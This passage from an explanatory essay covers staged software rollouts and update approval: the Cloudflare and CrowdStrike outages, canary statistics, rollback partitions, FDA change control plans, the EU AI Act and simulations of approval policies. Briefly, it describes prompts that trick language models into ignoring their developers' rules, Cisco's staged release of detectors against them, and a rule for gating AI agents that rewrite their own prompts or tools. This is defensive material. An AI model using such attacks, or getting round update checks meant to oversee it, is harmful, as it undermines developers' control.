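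A machine-learning system at Cloudflare, a company whose servers stand between websites and their visitors, failed in this way on 18 November 2025. One of its models estimates whether each request comes from a bot. The model needs a file listing its features, which are the traits of a request that it uses to make the estimate. Cloudflare (2025) explains that a database query rebuilt this file every five minutes and an automatic system sent it to the whole network. After engineers changed the database's permissions, the query began to return duplicate entries. The model normally used about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed the file past a limit of 200, and the software that handles web traffic crashed. Most traffic recovered after about three hours.

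Nobody had proposed a change to the model, so reviewers had nothing to approve. The engineers were applying the new permissions to one part of the database at a time, but this didn't contain the fault, because a bad file from any updated part went to every server. At first, good and bad files alternated, so the network kept recovering and failing, and the engineers suspected an attack.

### What a canary can detect

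A canary group limits the damage from a faulty update, provided the fault shows up there. If a fault strikes a share *p* of devices at random, one device escapes it with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* devices in the canary escape with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Therefore

chance of seeing at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a fault affects one device in 1,000, a canary release to 3,000 devices has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of including at least one device that fails. In general, if a fault affects a fraction *p* of devices, a 95% chance requires about 3/*p* devices, and a 99% chance requires about 4.6/*p*.

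A far smaller canary would probably have caught the July fault. Even if the file had crashed only half of the machines that received it, there would have been a 99.9% chance that at least one machine in a canary of ten crashed. But a clean result from 3,000 devices is consistent with a failure rate close to one in 1,000, which would break about 8,500 machines in a fleet of 8.5 million.

The formula covers only failures that appear while the operator is watching. If an update slowly fills a computer's memory and crashes it on the fifth day, a one-day canary will miss the fault however many devices it includes. When a fault can occur at any time, using more devices can make up for a shorter wait. A fault that causes one failure per 10,000 hours of use takes about 30,000 device-hours to detect with 95% probability, so the operator can run 3,000 devices for ten hours or 300 for a hundred. The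 wait should also be long enough to include routine events such as a weekly restart.

Some faults affect only one type of hardware. Suppose that type makes up 1% of the fleet and an update crashes one in 100 of those machines. Only one in 10,000 machines across the fleet would crash, so a random canary would need 30,000 devices to be likely to reveal the fault, whereas 300 devices of the affected type would be enough. Because the operator doesn't know in advance which type will be affected, the canary should include a few hundred devices of every important type. Volunteers are a poor substitute for this selection because they might all offer office laptops, which wouldn't reveal a fault in hospital servers.

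A loss of accuracy is harder to notice because the new version's mistakes look like the old version's. If a detector used to catch 95% of attacks and now catches 94%, an operator needs about 11,000 known attacks per version to detect the drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of missing it. Attacks in real use don't come with labels, so the operator may never collect that many.

The operator can still monitor changes in the model's outputs without labels. During Cloudflare's November outage, some customers were on an older version of the traffic software, which didn't crash but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who blocked suspected bots therefore turned away genuine visitors too. A canary test that checked only for crashes would have passed this version, although the scores were obviously wrong.

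Crashes unrelated to the update also make a faulty one harder to detect. If one computer in 500 crashes during the trial for other reasons, a canary of 3,000 will have about six crashes with a good update and nine with an update that crashes an extra machine in every 1,000. If the operator stops the rollout at 11 crashes, about 4% of good updates will trigger a false alarm, but the faulty update will be detected only 29% of the time. Detecting it 95% of the time, with 5% false alarms, requires about 27,000 devices. Crash reports that identify the component at fault can reduce the number of devices needed.

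### Setting stage size, waiting time and stop rules

Every machine in the first stage may fail, so that stage should be no larger than the number the operator can repair by hand. Later stages can grow in proportion to the evidence so far. If *n* devices have run without a failure, the operator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. In a next stage of *m* devices, the expected number of failures is then below

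*m* × 3/*n* = 3*m*/*n*

An operator who can tolerate 30 failures per stage can therefore make each stage ten times as large as the last. Starting with 30 machines, the stages for a fleet of 8.5 million would be 30, 300, 3,000, 30,000, 300,000, 3 million and the remaining machines, about 5.2 million. This calculation works only if the early machines resemble the later ones, so each stage needs a mix of hardware and customers.

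The wait between stages has to be long enough for a fault to appear, reports to arrive and somebody to stop the rollout. With ten-minute waits, the seventh stage would begin after an hour. CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw its faulty file, so at that speed the file would still have gone to every machine. The rollout must pause automatically when a stop rule applies, and a person can then decide whether to resume.

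The operator should write the stop rules before the rollout, when nobody is under pressure to explain away a bad result. For a security detector, the rules could limit crashes, missing reports and changes in the number of alarms. Missing reports matter because a computer that can't start can't report its failure. CrowdStrike measured its recovery by counting the sensors online, a number that normally varies by about 1% from week to week. In a canary group of 3,000 machines, a 1% variation is 30 machines, which could hide three that have crashed permanently. A clearer sign of a crash is a machine that confirms it has loaded the file and then stops communicating.

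Limits that are too strict can defeat their purpose. At 11 updates a day, a false-alarm rate of 4% would stop a harmless update roughly every other day, and staff might start to resume rollouts without looking into the cause.

### Recovering a computer that cannot start

Withdrawing the July file protected computers that connected afterwards, but it didn't repair those that already had the file on their disks. The sensor loads early in start-up so that it can catch malware that also starts early. At each restart, the sensor read the file and crashed Windows before the computer could download a replacement. Computer Weekly describes this as a boot loop.

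GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* reports that repairing each computer meant starting it in safe mode, a minimal form of Windows, and deleting the file. If each repair took 15 minutes, repairing 8.5 million machines would take more than two million hours of work. CrowdStrike introduced automated repair methods on 22 July. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that over 97% of Windows sensors were back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July.

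A rollback has to work when the updated software doesn't. Many phones and network devices therefore have two system partitions, separate areas of storage that each hold a complete copy of the system:

1. The device runs from partition A and writes the update to partition B.
2. It sets the boot loader, a small program that starts the operating system, to try B up to three times.
3. If B starts and passes a health check, the device marks it as good and keeps using it.
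4. If B fails all three times, the boot loader returns to A.

This requires neither a network connection nor a technician, because the update doesn't change the boot loader. The health check must be thorough, though, because if the device marks B as good as soon as the system starts, it can't automatically roll back after a crash five minutes later. For a learned model, the check could include loading the weights, running a few stored inputs with known answers and contacting the server.

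Two partitions protect only the files stored in them. CrowdStrike hadn't changed the sensor's code on 19 July, so a computer that went back to an older copy of the code but still read its rules from a shared folder could have crashed again. The device also needs a known good copy of each data file. It can write a marker to disk before it loads a new file, then delete the marker once the file has worked for long enough. If the marker is still there at the next start, the device loads the old copy.

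An attacker could use this fallback for a rollback attack by crashing the device on purpose, so the device should raise its stored version counter once the new version has passed its trial.

Cloudflare's servers had no automatic fallback of this kind in November 2025, so engineers had to insert an old feature file into the distribution queue by hand. The company then planned for its software to return to a known good state if a file is corrupt or too large, or to let traffic through without a bot score. Letting traffic through keeps websites available but also lets bots in. Cloudflare expects some services to let customers choose whether to allow or block traffic in these cases.

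### What CrowdStrike changed

Some of CrowdStrike's changes fix the bug itself. The sensor now supplies the 21st value and checks the length of its list before reading from it. The build tools compare each template's definition with the code, and tests put a real pattern in every field. These measures would have stopped the July file, but the next fault may be one that nobody has thought to check for.

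Staged release can contain such a fault even if no one predicted it. In his written statement to Congress, *Testimony of Adam Meyers*, Meyers (2024) said that CrowdStrike now releases new rules to increasingly large groups, called rings, and can return to the earlier rules if it sees a problem. Each new rule must pass a canary test, and CrowdStrike collects data for a set period before moving the rule to the next ring. At the hearing, Meyers said of the change, "we are now treating the content updates as code".

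Customers also gained control over activation. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) explains that customers can set different schedules for test machines, workstations and critical systems, or keep a group of machines on one version of the content. Machines kept on an old version don't receive rules for new attacks. If most hospitals choose late delivery, the early rings will contain few machines like theirs, so CrowdStrike needs test machines that imitate them.

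By July 2025, the sensor could also detect that a computer was repeatedly crashing and automatically switch it to safe mode. This addresses the reason withdrawing the file helped so little in 2024. CrowdStrike's account includes no figures on how often the automatic recovery or the rings have stopped a real fault.

### Attack detectors that run side by side

Language-model applications need similar protection against attacks, such as prompts that trick a model into ignoring its developers' rules. Detectors screen the prompts and answers, but attackers keep finding ways around them. In *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks*, Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe how the technology company Cisco releases new versions of its detectors. They cite the CrowdStrike outage as one of the failures they want to avoid.

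Cisco installs each new version of a detector on its servers next to the old one and never edits a detector that is in use. A routing program determines which version handles each customer's requests. Cisco activates a version by moving customers to it and rolls back by returning them to the old version, which is still running. Usually one version serves customers while another runs in shadow mode.

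The speed of a release depends on what has changed. An analyst can write a text-matching rule against a new attack without retraining a model. Cisco runs the rule on all the prompts in its database, inspects every difference in the results, tests the complete detector and then releases it gradually. The tests are quick because the machine-learning part hasn't changed, so the system can reuse its stored scores.

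Releasing a new machine-learning model takes days to weeks. Staff compare it with the old model on selected prompts and add text-matching rules to correct systematic errors. They then run it in shadow mode before moving customers over in groups. They decide whether to proceed based on changes in false alarms, the share of attacks caught and the total number of prompts flagged.

The gradual release is worth keeping even for a simple text-matching rule. Swanda and colleagues justify the faster route by arguing that such a rule has a more predictable effect than a new model. They are right about which prompts it will flag, but CrowdStrike's July file also consisted of pattern-matching rules, and it failed because the software couldn't process one of them.

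They also claim that a new version can't affect existing ones. This is true of the old detectors' answers, but a fault in the routing program could still affect every customer, and a new version that used too much memory could slow down the others. The paper reports no measurements of outages or false alarms. The approach suits servers better than laptops, where two security sensors in the same kernel could interfere with each other.

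### When a security update is urgent

The obvious objection to releasing updates in stages is that a slow release leaves most customers exposed to an attack that the vendor already knows how to stop. Meyers stressed in his testimony that a defender has to act faster than the adversary.

A rough calculation shows when this objection holds. Meyers told Congress that CrowdStrike's process had worked for a decade without such an incident. At 11 updates a day, a decade is about 40,000 updates, so one failure affecting 8.5 million machines averages about 210 crashed machines per update. With the seven stages above and two-hour waits, the last machines receive an update after 12 hours. If releasing it to everyone immediately would protect more than about 18 machines an hour from attackers during that time, and a compromised machine is as bad as a crashed one, immediate release does less harm. The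 estimate depends on a single failure and a constant release rate, so it gives only an order of magnitude.

Little is publicly known about how many attacks a typical rule prevents in its first hours. But CrowdStrike had little reason to rush the July file, since it released the file to collect data on possible new attack techniques.

In December 2025, Cloudflare had a stronger reason to hurry, because it was protecting customers against a critical flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. To do this, its software needed to examine larger requests, and Cloudflare (2025) reports that engineers rolled out this change gradually. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger requests, so they turned it off. That second change wasn't urgent, but they made it through a separate system that reaches every server within seconds. It triggered an old bug that affected websites accounting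 for 28% of Cloudflare's HTTP traffic for about 25 minutes.

The incident affected only customers with both the older traffic software and a particular set of security rules, so a canary on the newer software would not have revealed the problem. It also shows that switching something off can be dangerous. Cloudflare had used the same off switch many times, but never on a rule of this type.

Cloudflare had begun to build staged releases for settings after the November outage but hadn't finished. It later said the main thing the two outages had in common was that settings could be changed worldwide within seconds. In 2026, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* announced that the company had completed the work that would have prevented both.

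An emergency procedure can shorten the stages without skipping them. A vendor could send an urgent rule to a few dozen varied machines for ten minutes, then to customers already under attack, and then to everyone else in two or three large steps. Ten minutes would probably have been enough to expose the fault on 19 July, because the sensor crashed the next time Windows notified it of activity on a named pipe. A test that short won't reveal a slow memory leak or a small loss of accuracy.

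## Medical devices: changes the regulator authorises in advance

CrowdStrike could send a new detection rule to millions of computers without asking anyone outside the company. By contrast, the maker of a medical device in the United States, such as an AI tool for reading scans, needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it, and generally needs authorisation for significant changes too.

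A maker can apply by one of three routes. In a 510(k) submission, it shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A De Novo request is for a new type of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval is for devices with the highest risk. After a 510(k) clearance, the maker needs a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The rule after premarket approval is stricter and covers any change that affects safety or effectiveness, with some exceptions.

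These rules suit a device that stays much the same for years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to remain largely unchanged. Retraining can alter any of a model's outputs, so a maker that retrained every three months to keep up with new scanners and patients might need four submissions a year. Makers generally lock their models after authorisation, according to *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI that changes in use.

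FDA suggested an alternative in 2019, the predetermined change control plan, and Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorises both, the maker can later make those changes without a new submission.

This splits approval into two steps. FDA approves a rule for future versions before any of them exists. The maker then decides whether a particular candidate satisfies the rule and may release it if it does.

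### What a plan contains

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how to write a plan and describes each of its three parts in detail. FDA issued the current edition on 18 August 2025 (Yoo, 2025, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*). It keeps the same three parts, and it also contains a decision flowchart and example scenarios (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

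The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the performance the maker expects from it. FDA recommends keeping the list to a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. Suitable changes include retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting images from another company's scanner and adding an input such as the patient's age. A maker can also plan to improve the device for a group of patients it already covers but for whom data used to be scarce.

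The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the maker will carry out each change. It covers four subjects:

- **Data.** The maker explains how it will collect new data and keep the test data away from the developers. The test data should generally come from several sites that supplied none of the training data.
- **Retraining.** The maker states which parts of the model may change and what will trigger retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or a measured drift.
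- **Performance.** The maker fixes the measurements, statistical tests and pass marks in advance. It compares each new version with both the previous version and the original device, since small losses could otherwise add up over successive updates.
- **Updating.** The maker describes how a new version will reach devices, what it will tell users and how it will monitor the results.

FDA mostly asks makers questions about updates and lets them decide the answers. For example, it asks whether users can refuse an update, whether the maker has criteria for a rollback, and how someone will check that a device's alarms still work after an update. Whether a hospital has the right to decline an update may therefore depend on the device. FDA also asks whether the maker will run old patient data through the new model and tell patients if the result has changed in a way that matters to their care.

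The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately and of all the changes together. For example, one change might let a detector accept noisier images from a cheaper scanner, and another might make it more sensitive. Each might pass its own test, but together they could produce many false alarms.

FDA's guidance isn't binding, so a maker can propose a plan in another form. But once FDA authorises a plan, the maker has to follow it.

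### One hospital or all of them

The maker must say whether each change will be global (the same on every device) or local (different at different sites or for different patients). For a local change, FDA also asks which local conditions justify it. In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it to work better for patients with a particular condition and installs the new version only at the hospitals where it applies.

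Unlike a voice profile on an iPhone, a hospital's own version of the ventilator software affects every patient ventilated there, and most of them will never know it exists, so it needs the same kind of approval as a shared model. Local versions are also harder to monitor. If 50 hospitals each run their own, a fault in one version may harm patients at a single site and can be detected only from that site's records.

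The plan also has to distinguish manual from automatic implementation. A change is manual if any step requires a person to act, review or decide, and automatic (FDA also uses the term "continuous learning") if software implements it without human involvement. FDA is willing to consider plans for automatic changes but notes that they are more complex, and it suggests limiting how far an update may go.

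When changes are automatic, authorising the plan may be the last decision a person makes before patients receive a new version, so the test has to work without human supervision. For example, if an alarm adjusts its own threshold each night, the maker could restrict the threshold to values between 0.6 and 0.7 and test that whole range before the device goes on sale, as a tester can with MeloTune's corrections.

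### Fewer false alarms in intensive care

FDA's guidance gives six hypothetical devices as examples. One is intensive care software that reads the heart's electrical activity, blood pressure and blood oxygen from a bedside monitor and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. FDA replaces most of the numbers with letters, so suppose that the software detects 92% of unstable episodes (its sensitivity) and gives six false alarms per patient per day.

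The maker expects more training data to reduce the false alarms, and it proposes this change in its first application. Its plan describes how it will collect the data and test the result. The maker will release a retrained version only if false alarms fall by a statistically significant amount and sensitivity is at most 3 percentage points below the original device's (the non-inferiority margin). FDA reviews and authorises both the device and the plan before the retrained model exists.

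A year later, the maker has enough recordings and trains a candidate. Its evaluation team tests the candidate on 1,000 unstable episodes that the developers have never seen. The original software detects 920 of them and the candidate 915. Only the original detects 35 of the episodes, and only the candidate detects another 30.

The measured loss in sensitivity over 1,000 episodes is half a percentage point. The 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance variation, runs from a loss of 2.1 points to a gain of 1.1. Even a 2.1-point loss is within the 3-point margin, so the candidate passes on sensitivity. False alarms fall from six to four a day, a statistically significant improvement.

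The maker's own staff now approve this version and record the decision, as FDA's quality rules require. They update the label, tell the hospitals how the new version performs and release the software. FDA receives no new submission. Depending on the plan, hospital technicians may install the update, or the software may install it when the device isn't in use.

In a second version of the story, the maker retrains the model and finds that the model can now predict instability before it begins. The maker needs a new submission before it can advertise this, because the authorised plan covers only the detection of instability that has already started. The test on 1,000 episodes can't show how often an early warning is right. A false warning could also cause a different kind of harm, since a doctor might give a powerful drug to a patient who would have stayed stable.

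### Changes outside the plan and failed tests

By law, a plan can't change a device's intended use. FDA also thinks most changes to the conditions and patients a device is intended for would be too hard to judge in advance. It may accept some, such as a change that allows use with an additional device.

FDA illustrates which changes require a submission with the example of software that helps primary care staff assess skin lesions. The plan allows the maker to add phones and tablets whose cameras meet a minimum specification, so adding two smartphones that meet it requires no submission. Adding a thermographic camera, which records heat, requires one. A version that patients use themselves also requires one, because their lack of medical training creates risks that the plan does not address.

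An unplanned change falls outside the plan even if it tests well. In another example, software checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes, and its maker trains it to detect collapsed lungs as well. The new function is as accurate as the old one, but the maker still has to file a new submission.

A planned change can also fall outside the plan if the maker tests it differently. In the ventilator example, the maker has to use a different reference standard, the method for establishing the correct answer in each test case. FDA then requires a new submission even though the plan included the change. The reference standard determines what counts as an error, so a maker free to replace it could make a failing model pass.

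If a candidate fails its test, the maker must record the failure and leave the old version in place. However, if an investigation finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as a damaged file, the maker may repeat the test. Because the maker conducts that investigation, an optimistic company could excuse several failures and keep testing until a candidate passed.

Releasing a significant change that departs from the plan can make the device illegal to sell, and FDA can ask a court to stop sales or have the devices seized. The maker can always skip a planned change or submit it for ordinary review.

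Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission too. Otherwise, a maker whose candidate missed the pass mark could lower the mark. If FDA and the maker can't agree on a plan, FDA may authorise the device without one.

### A real update: Fibresolve

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, analyses CT scans of the chest to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. When scans are inconclusive, doctors may have to surgically remove a sample of lung tissue, which carries a risk of death. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024, together with a change control plan.

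*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version. It adds a network that uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air they can breathe out after a full breath) as well as the scan. If any of these details is missing, the software uses the first version.

They tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had IPF. The first version found 34 of the 83 (41.0%) and the second found 37 (44.6%). Among the 217 patients without IPF, false alarms fell from 29 to 26. On the thin-slice scans for which Fibresolve is intended, the first version found 22 of 40 cases and the second found 23.

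The two versions disagreed about ten of the 300 patients, and these totals imply that the new version was right about eight of them. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time, so this is weak evidence of an improvement. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues also describe the gains as modest and not statistically significant.

The plan didn't require an improvement, though, only that sensitivity not fall by more than a non-inferiority margin of 10 percentage points. The new version passed easily, with a 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity of −1.2 to +9.1 points. The margin was generous, since a ten-point loss from 41% would mean missing about a quarter of the patients the first version finds. Overall sensitivity also had to exceed 30%, but with enough patients in the test, a version that found only 32% of IPF cases could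 have met both limits.

The first version had already been validated on the same 300 patients. Testing both versions on the same cases makes the comparison precise, but it can't show how the new version performs on different patients. At least one author is also affiliated with IMVARIA.

Fibresolve also did not learn from its use in hospitals. The plan let IMVARIA release an improved design without a new submission, but the developers trained the new network on the same group of patients as the first version and tested it on patients from registries and trials that ran between 2005 and 2018.

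### How many devices have a plan

*Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found that 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had such a plan, as reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). FDA authorised the first of the 43 in the third quarter of 2023. Dabek and colleagues regard the low number as a missed opportunity and say that the barriers remain unidentified.

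Use of change control plans may be growing. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a 2026 preprint, found 34 radiology AI devices with plans by April 2026, 22 of which FDA had cleared in 2025. Most of the planned changes concerned retraining, compatibility with more equipment, or improvements to the algorithm. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists final guidance on change control plans for all medical devices, not just those that use AI, among FDA's priorities for 2026.

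There doesn't seem to be a published count of devices that use a plan for continual learning. The number is probably very small, since makers generally lock their models and only 43 of the 794 devices had a plan of any kind. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that the August 2025 guidance does not give devices blanket permission to learn on their own.

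### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act also lets a provider define changes in advance. Before a high-risk AI system goes on sale, its provider has to show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the law's requirements. For many medical devices, this involves a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has designated to check products. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new assessment. But if a system continues to learn after it goes on sale, a change doesn't count as substantial when the provider determined it at the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation.

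*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law doesn't specify how precisely the provider must describe these changes. A provider might write only "retraining on new hospital data", or it might specify the data, the test and the pass mark, as FDA would expect. The paper calls FDA's plan the most developed model available.

Medical devices also have to comply with the EU's Medical Device Regulation, whose rules on changes differ from the AI Act's, so an update that the provider defined in advance under the AI Act might still require a new assessment under the Medical Device Regulation. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* discusses a proposal to add change control plans to that regulation as well, which would reduce the mismatch.

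Article 15(4) of the AI Act deals with feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence the data it later learns from. Suppose the intensive care software correctly warns that a patient is becoming unstable, and a nurse treats the patient in time. The patient recovers, so the record shows an alarm followed by nothing serious. If the maker labels this as a false alarm and retrains the software on it, the software learns not to warn about patients like this one, even though the warning helped.

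The article requires providers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will affect future inputs, and to take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain. It doesn't prescribe a method, but in this case the maker could record which treatment followed each alarm and have doctors judge whether the alarm was justified.

The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the AI Act, postponed these requirements. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis report that the main requirements for high-risk systems will now apply from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by Annex I, which lists product safety laws, including the one on medical devices. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as prioritising emergency patients.

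### Who judges the new version

The main objection to advance approval is that it leaves too much judgement to the company that profits from the update. FDA normally sees the test results before patients receive a significant change, but under a plan the maker produces the same information and keeps it in its own files. FDA doesn't intend to reassess changes made under the plan when the maker later submits something else for review. The maker also decides whether a change fits the plan's description, why a test failed and whether poor results in hospitals justify a rollback.

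People outside the company and FDA can check little of this. Dabek and colleagues found that public documents for 72% of the 43 devices reported the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how the maker would notify users. The public summaries reviewed in the radiology preprint contained neither continuous performance monitoring nor the amount of drift that would trigger retraining. The preprint argues that FDA should require standard reporting of such controls before it authorises a plan. FDA's database of harmful events doesn't help much either, because, as *AEGIS* explains, a gradual loss of accuracy isn't a reportable event.

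Supporters reply that FDA authorises the limits and tests before the maker knows the results. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, argues that acceptance criteria fixed in advance let makers improve devices quickly without weakening oversight. A plan is stricter than ordinary review in one respect, because the maker commits to a test and a pass mark before training the model. When preparing a new submission, a maker may already know which measurements make its model look good.

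This is a good reply when the plan is specific and the pass mark is demanding. It is less convincing for a margin as wide as Fibresolve's, because authorising a lenient test early doesn't make it stricter. Stricter plans also have a drawback. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* notes that a plan covers only changes the maker can foresee when applying, and that makers of innovative AI often can't foresee them. This gives makers a reason to write broad descriptions, which FDA has reason to reject.

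Publishing each plan's pass marks and the results of every update made under it would let outside experts judge whether FDA had set tight enough limits. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues did this for Fibresolve, so anyone can see that the new version passed an undemanding test.

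## How repeated approvals can wear down accuracy, and how much evidence a change needs

Fibresolve's second version had to stay within 10 percentage points of the first. If IMVARIA trains a third and fourth version, it could compare each with the original or with the version it replaces. In its guidance, FDA asks for both comparisons, because small permitted losses can add up from one version to the next.

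Suppose a model detects 90% of obstacles and each new version may be up to one point worse than its predecessor. After ten approvals, the model could detect only 80%. Every version would have passed its test, but the board would not approve the last one as a direct replacement for the first. If the board instead compares every candidate with the original, the lowest acceptable rate stays at 89% however many versions it releases. With a margin of ε, *k* approvals can lower the detection rate by up to *k* × ε if each version is compared with its predecessor, and by up to ε if every version is compared with the original.

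These are the largest losses the two rules allow. A non-inferiority test passes a candidate only if the data rule out a loss as large as the margin, so a version a full point worse will usually fail. But if the test is large enough, a version half a point worse will usually pass, and twenty such versions in a row would also lower accuracy by ten points. Statisticians call this gradual loss bio-creep. The term comes from drug trials that compare each new drug with the last one to pass.

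### Six ways to approve updates

*Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2021) simulates a manufacturer that keeps submitting updates to a diagnostic model. It compares six approval policies because FDA's 2019 proposal for change plans hadn't specified how to decide on each update.

The simulated manufacturer may submit anything, including worse models. A real developer can submit a worse model innocently, for example after removing some inputs to make a test cheaper. Feng and colleagues add that manufacturers have made worthless changes to extend a patent or to make competitors match a product that keeps changing.

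The model's two measures are sensitivity and specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears. A candidate is acceptable if neither measure is more than 5 points below the reference version's and at least one is above it. The policies are:

- **Blind** approves every candidate.
- **Fixed** keeps the first version forever.
- **Reset** tests each candidate against the latest approved version, with a 5% risk of error per test.
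- **Baseline** tests each candidate against the first version, also with a 5% risk.
- **BAC** (for "bad approval count") tests each candidate against every version approved so far and limits the total risk across many tests.
- **BABR** (for "bad approval and benchmark ratios") works like BAC but permits more risk after a version has proved better than its predecessors.

The study's preprint, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), gives average results over 50 runs. The table shows the sensitivity of the last approved version in two of the scenarios. Specificity followed the same pattern.

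| Policy | Candidates slowly get worse | Candidates improve, then alternate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Blind | no better than guessing | 71.1% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% |

In the first scenario, each candidate is 2.5 points worse than the current version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measures swap roles each time. Each step is acceptable because it improves one measure and keeps the loss on the other within the margin. But after two steps, both measures are 1.25 points lower than at the start. Reset approved about nine such updates and lost more than seven points of sensitivity. Baseline approved about one, because the second would have left both measures below the original.

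Larger tests wouldn't have prevented the decline under Reset. They can speed it up, because they make it easier to prove that a loss of 2.5 points lies within a margin of 5.

In the second scenario, the candidates improved for 15 periods, then alternated between ten periods of decline and ten of improvement. The first version was poor, so nearly every later candidate looked acceptable in comparison. Baseline approved about 42 updates, good and bad, and the model lost much of its earlier improvement. A fixed reference limits the loss from the starting point but doesn't protect later improvements. If a model has risen from 90% to 95%, a rule that allows a one-point drop from the original still lets it fall to 89%. BAC avoids both problems by comparing each candidate with all earlier approved versions, so in this example the limit would be 94%.

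When most candidates are good, a cautious approval policy delays improvements. In another scenario, the manufacturer retrained a simple model on a growing set of patients. Every policy that allowed updates eventually reached a sensitivity of about 95%, but some took longer. Averaged over the 40 periods, sensitivity was 92.2% under Blind and 82.5% under BAC.

BAC can also fail when the patient population changes over time. Feng and colleagues simulated candidates that were worse on average but better at certain moments. BAC approved some of them at those moments, and by the end its sensitivity was 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the original model. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) confirms that this kind of error control holds only for data from an unchanging distribution, and explores policies that tolerate shifts.

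The study also covers only software whose predictions don't change the outcomes they predict. It doesn't cover an intensive care alarm, because nurses act on the alarm and can change the patient's outcome.

### Testing many candidates

Even with a good reference, repeated testing produces mistakes. Suppose a team submits twenty useless candidates and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

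1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

For harmful candidates, each chance of approval is below 5%, so 64% is an upper limit. A team that keeps trying can get a useless update approved without cheating.

The board can split its error allowance across the twenty candidates. If it tests each one at 0.25%, the chance of one or more false passes is at most 20 × 0.25% = 5%, even if the tests aren't independent. The stricter test needs about 2.2 times as many cases as a 5% test to keep an 80% chance of detecting the same real improvement.

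A manufacturer that updates its model for years doesn't know how many candidates it will have. BAC therefore limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window. In the simulations, the limit is 0.2 per 15 periods, which still permits about two bad approvals over 150 periods. Each test uses part of this allowance, which becomes available again when the test drops out of the window. If the window never ended, the allowance would run out and later improvements would have almost no chance of approval. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could review the model thoroughly every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic policy.

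BAC tests a candidate against the oldest approved version first and stops at the first failure. It doesn't need to split the allowance among these comparisons, because an unacceptable candidate can be approved only if it passes at least one test it should fail, and the first such test already limits that risk.

BABR restores some of the allowance when a version proves better than the previous benchmark, the last version to have shown a clear improvement. If every approval counted, a manufacturer could gain more allowance by switching back and forth between two equivalent models.

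All this assumes that the developers haven't seen the test cases. Feng and colleagues test each candidate only on cases collected after the manufacturer submits it, because the manufacturer may have used any earlier cases for training. After the test, those cases can be used to train later candidates.

Fresh test cases are expensive if, for example, several specialists have to agree on every diagnosis. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) studies how a developer can safely use the same test set more than once. A developer who sees exact scores can keep adjusting a model until it fits those particular cases. A developer who learns only whether each candidate passed has much less information to exploit. There are two possible candidates for the second round, one if the first passed and one if it failed, and four for the third. Five rounds allow at most 1 + 2 + 4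 + 8 + 16 = 31 possible candidates, and the board can set its error allowance to cover them all.

Splitting 5% equally among 31 would leave only 0.16% for each. The paper's correction is less severe because it takes into account that successive versions tend to resemble each other. The FDA also lists the reuse of a central test set among its research projects.

### The Evidence-Governed Adoption rule

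*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* combines several of these safeguards into one rule for AI agents that rewrite their own prompts, memory or tools. Its author, Subodh Lonkar, is an independent researcher who has tested the rule only in simulation, never on a working agent. A candidate has to meet these conditions:

1. Its developers freeze it before anyone draws the test data.
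2. The evaluators use fresh cases and run both the candidate and the version it is compared with on each case.
3. On at least one goal chosen in advance, the candidate beats the current version by a set minimum.
4. On every protected ability, it stays within a set margin of a fixed reference version.
5. It meets all absolute requirements, such as limits on which tools it may use. A high score can't make up for breaking one.

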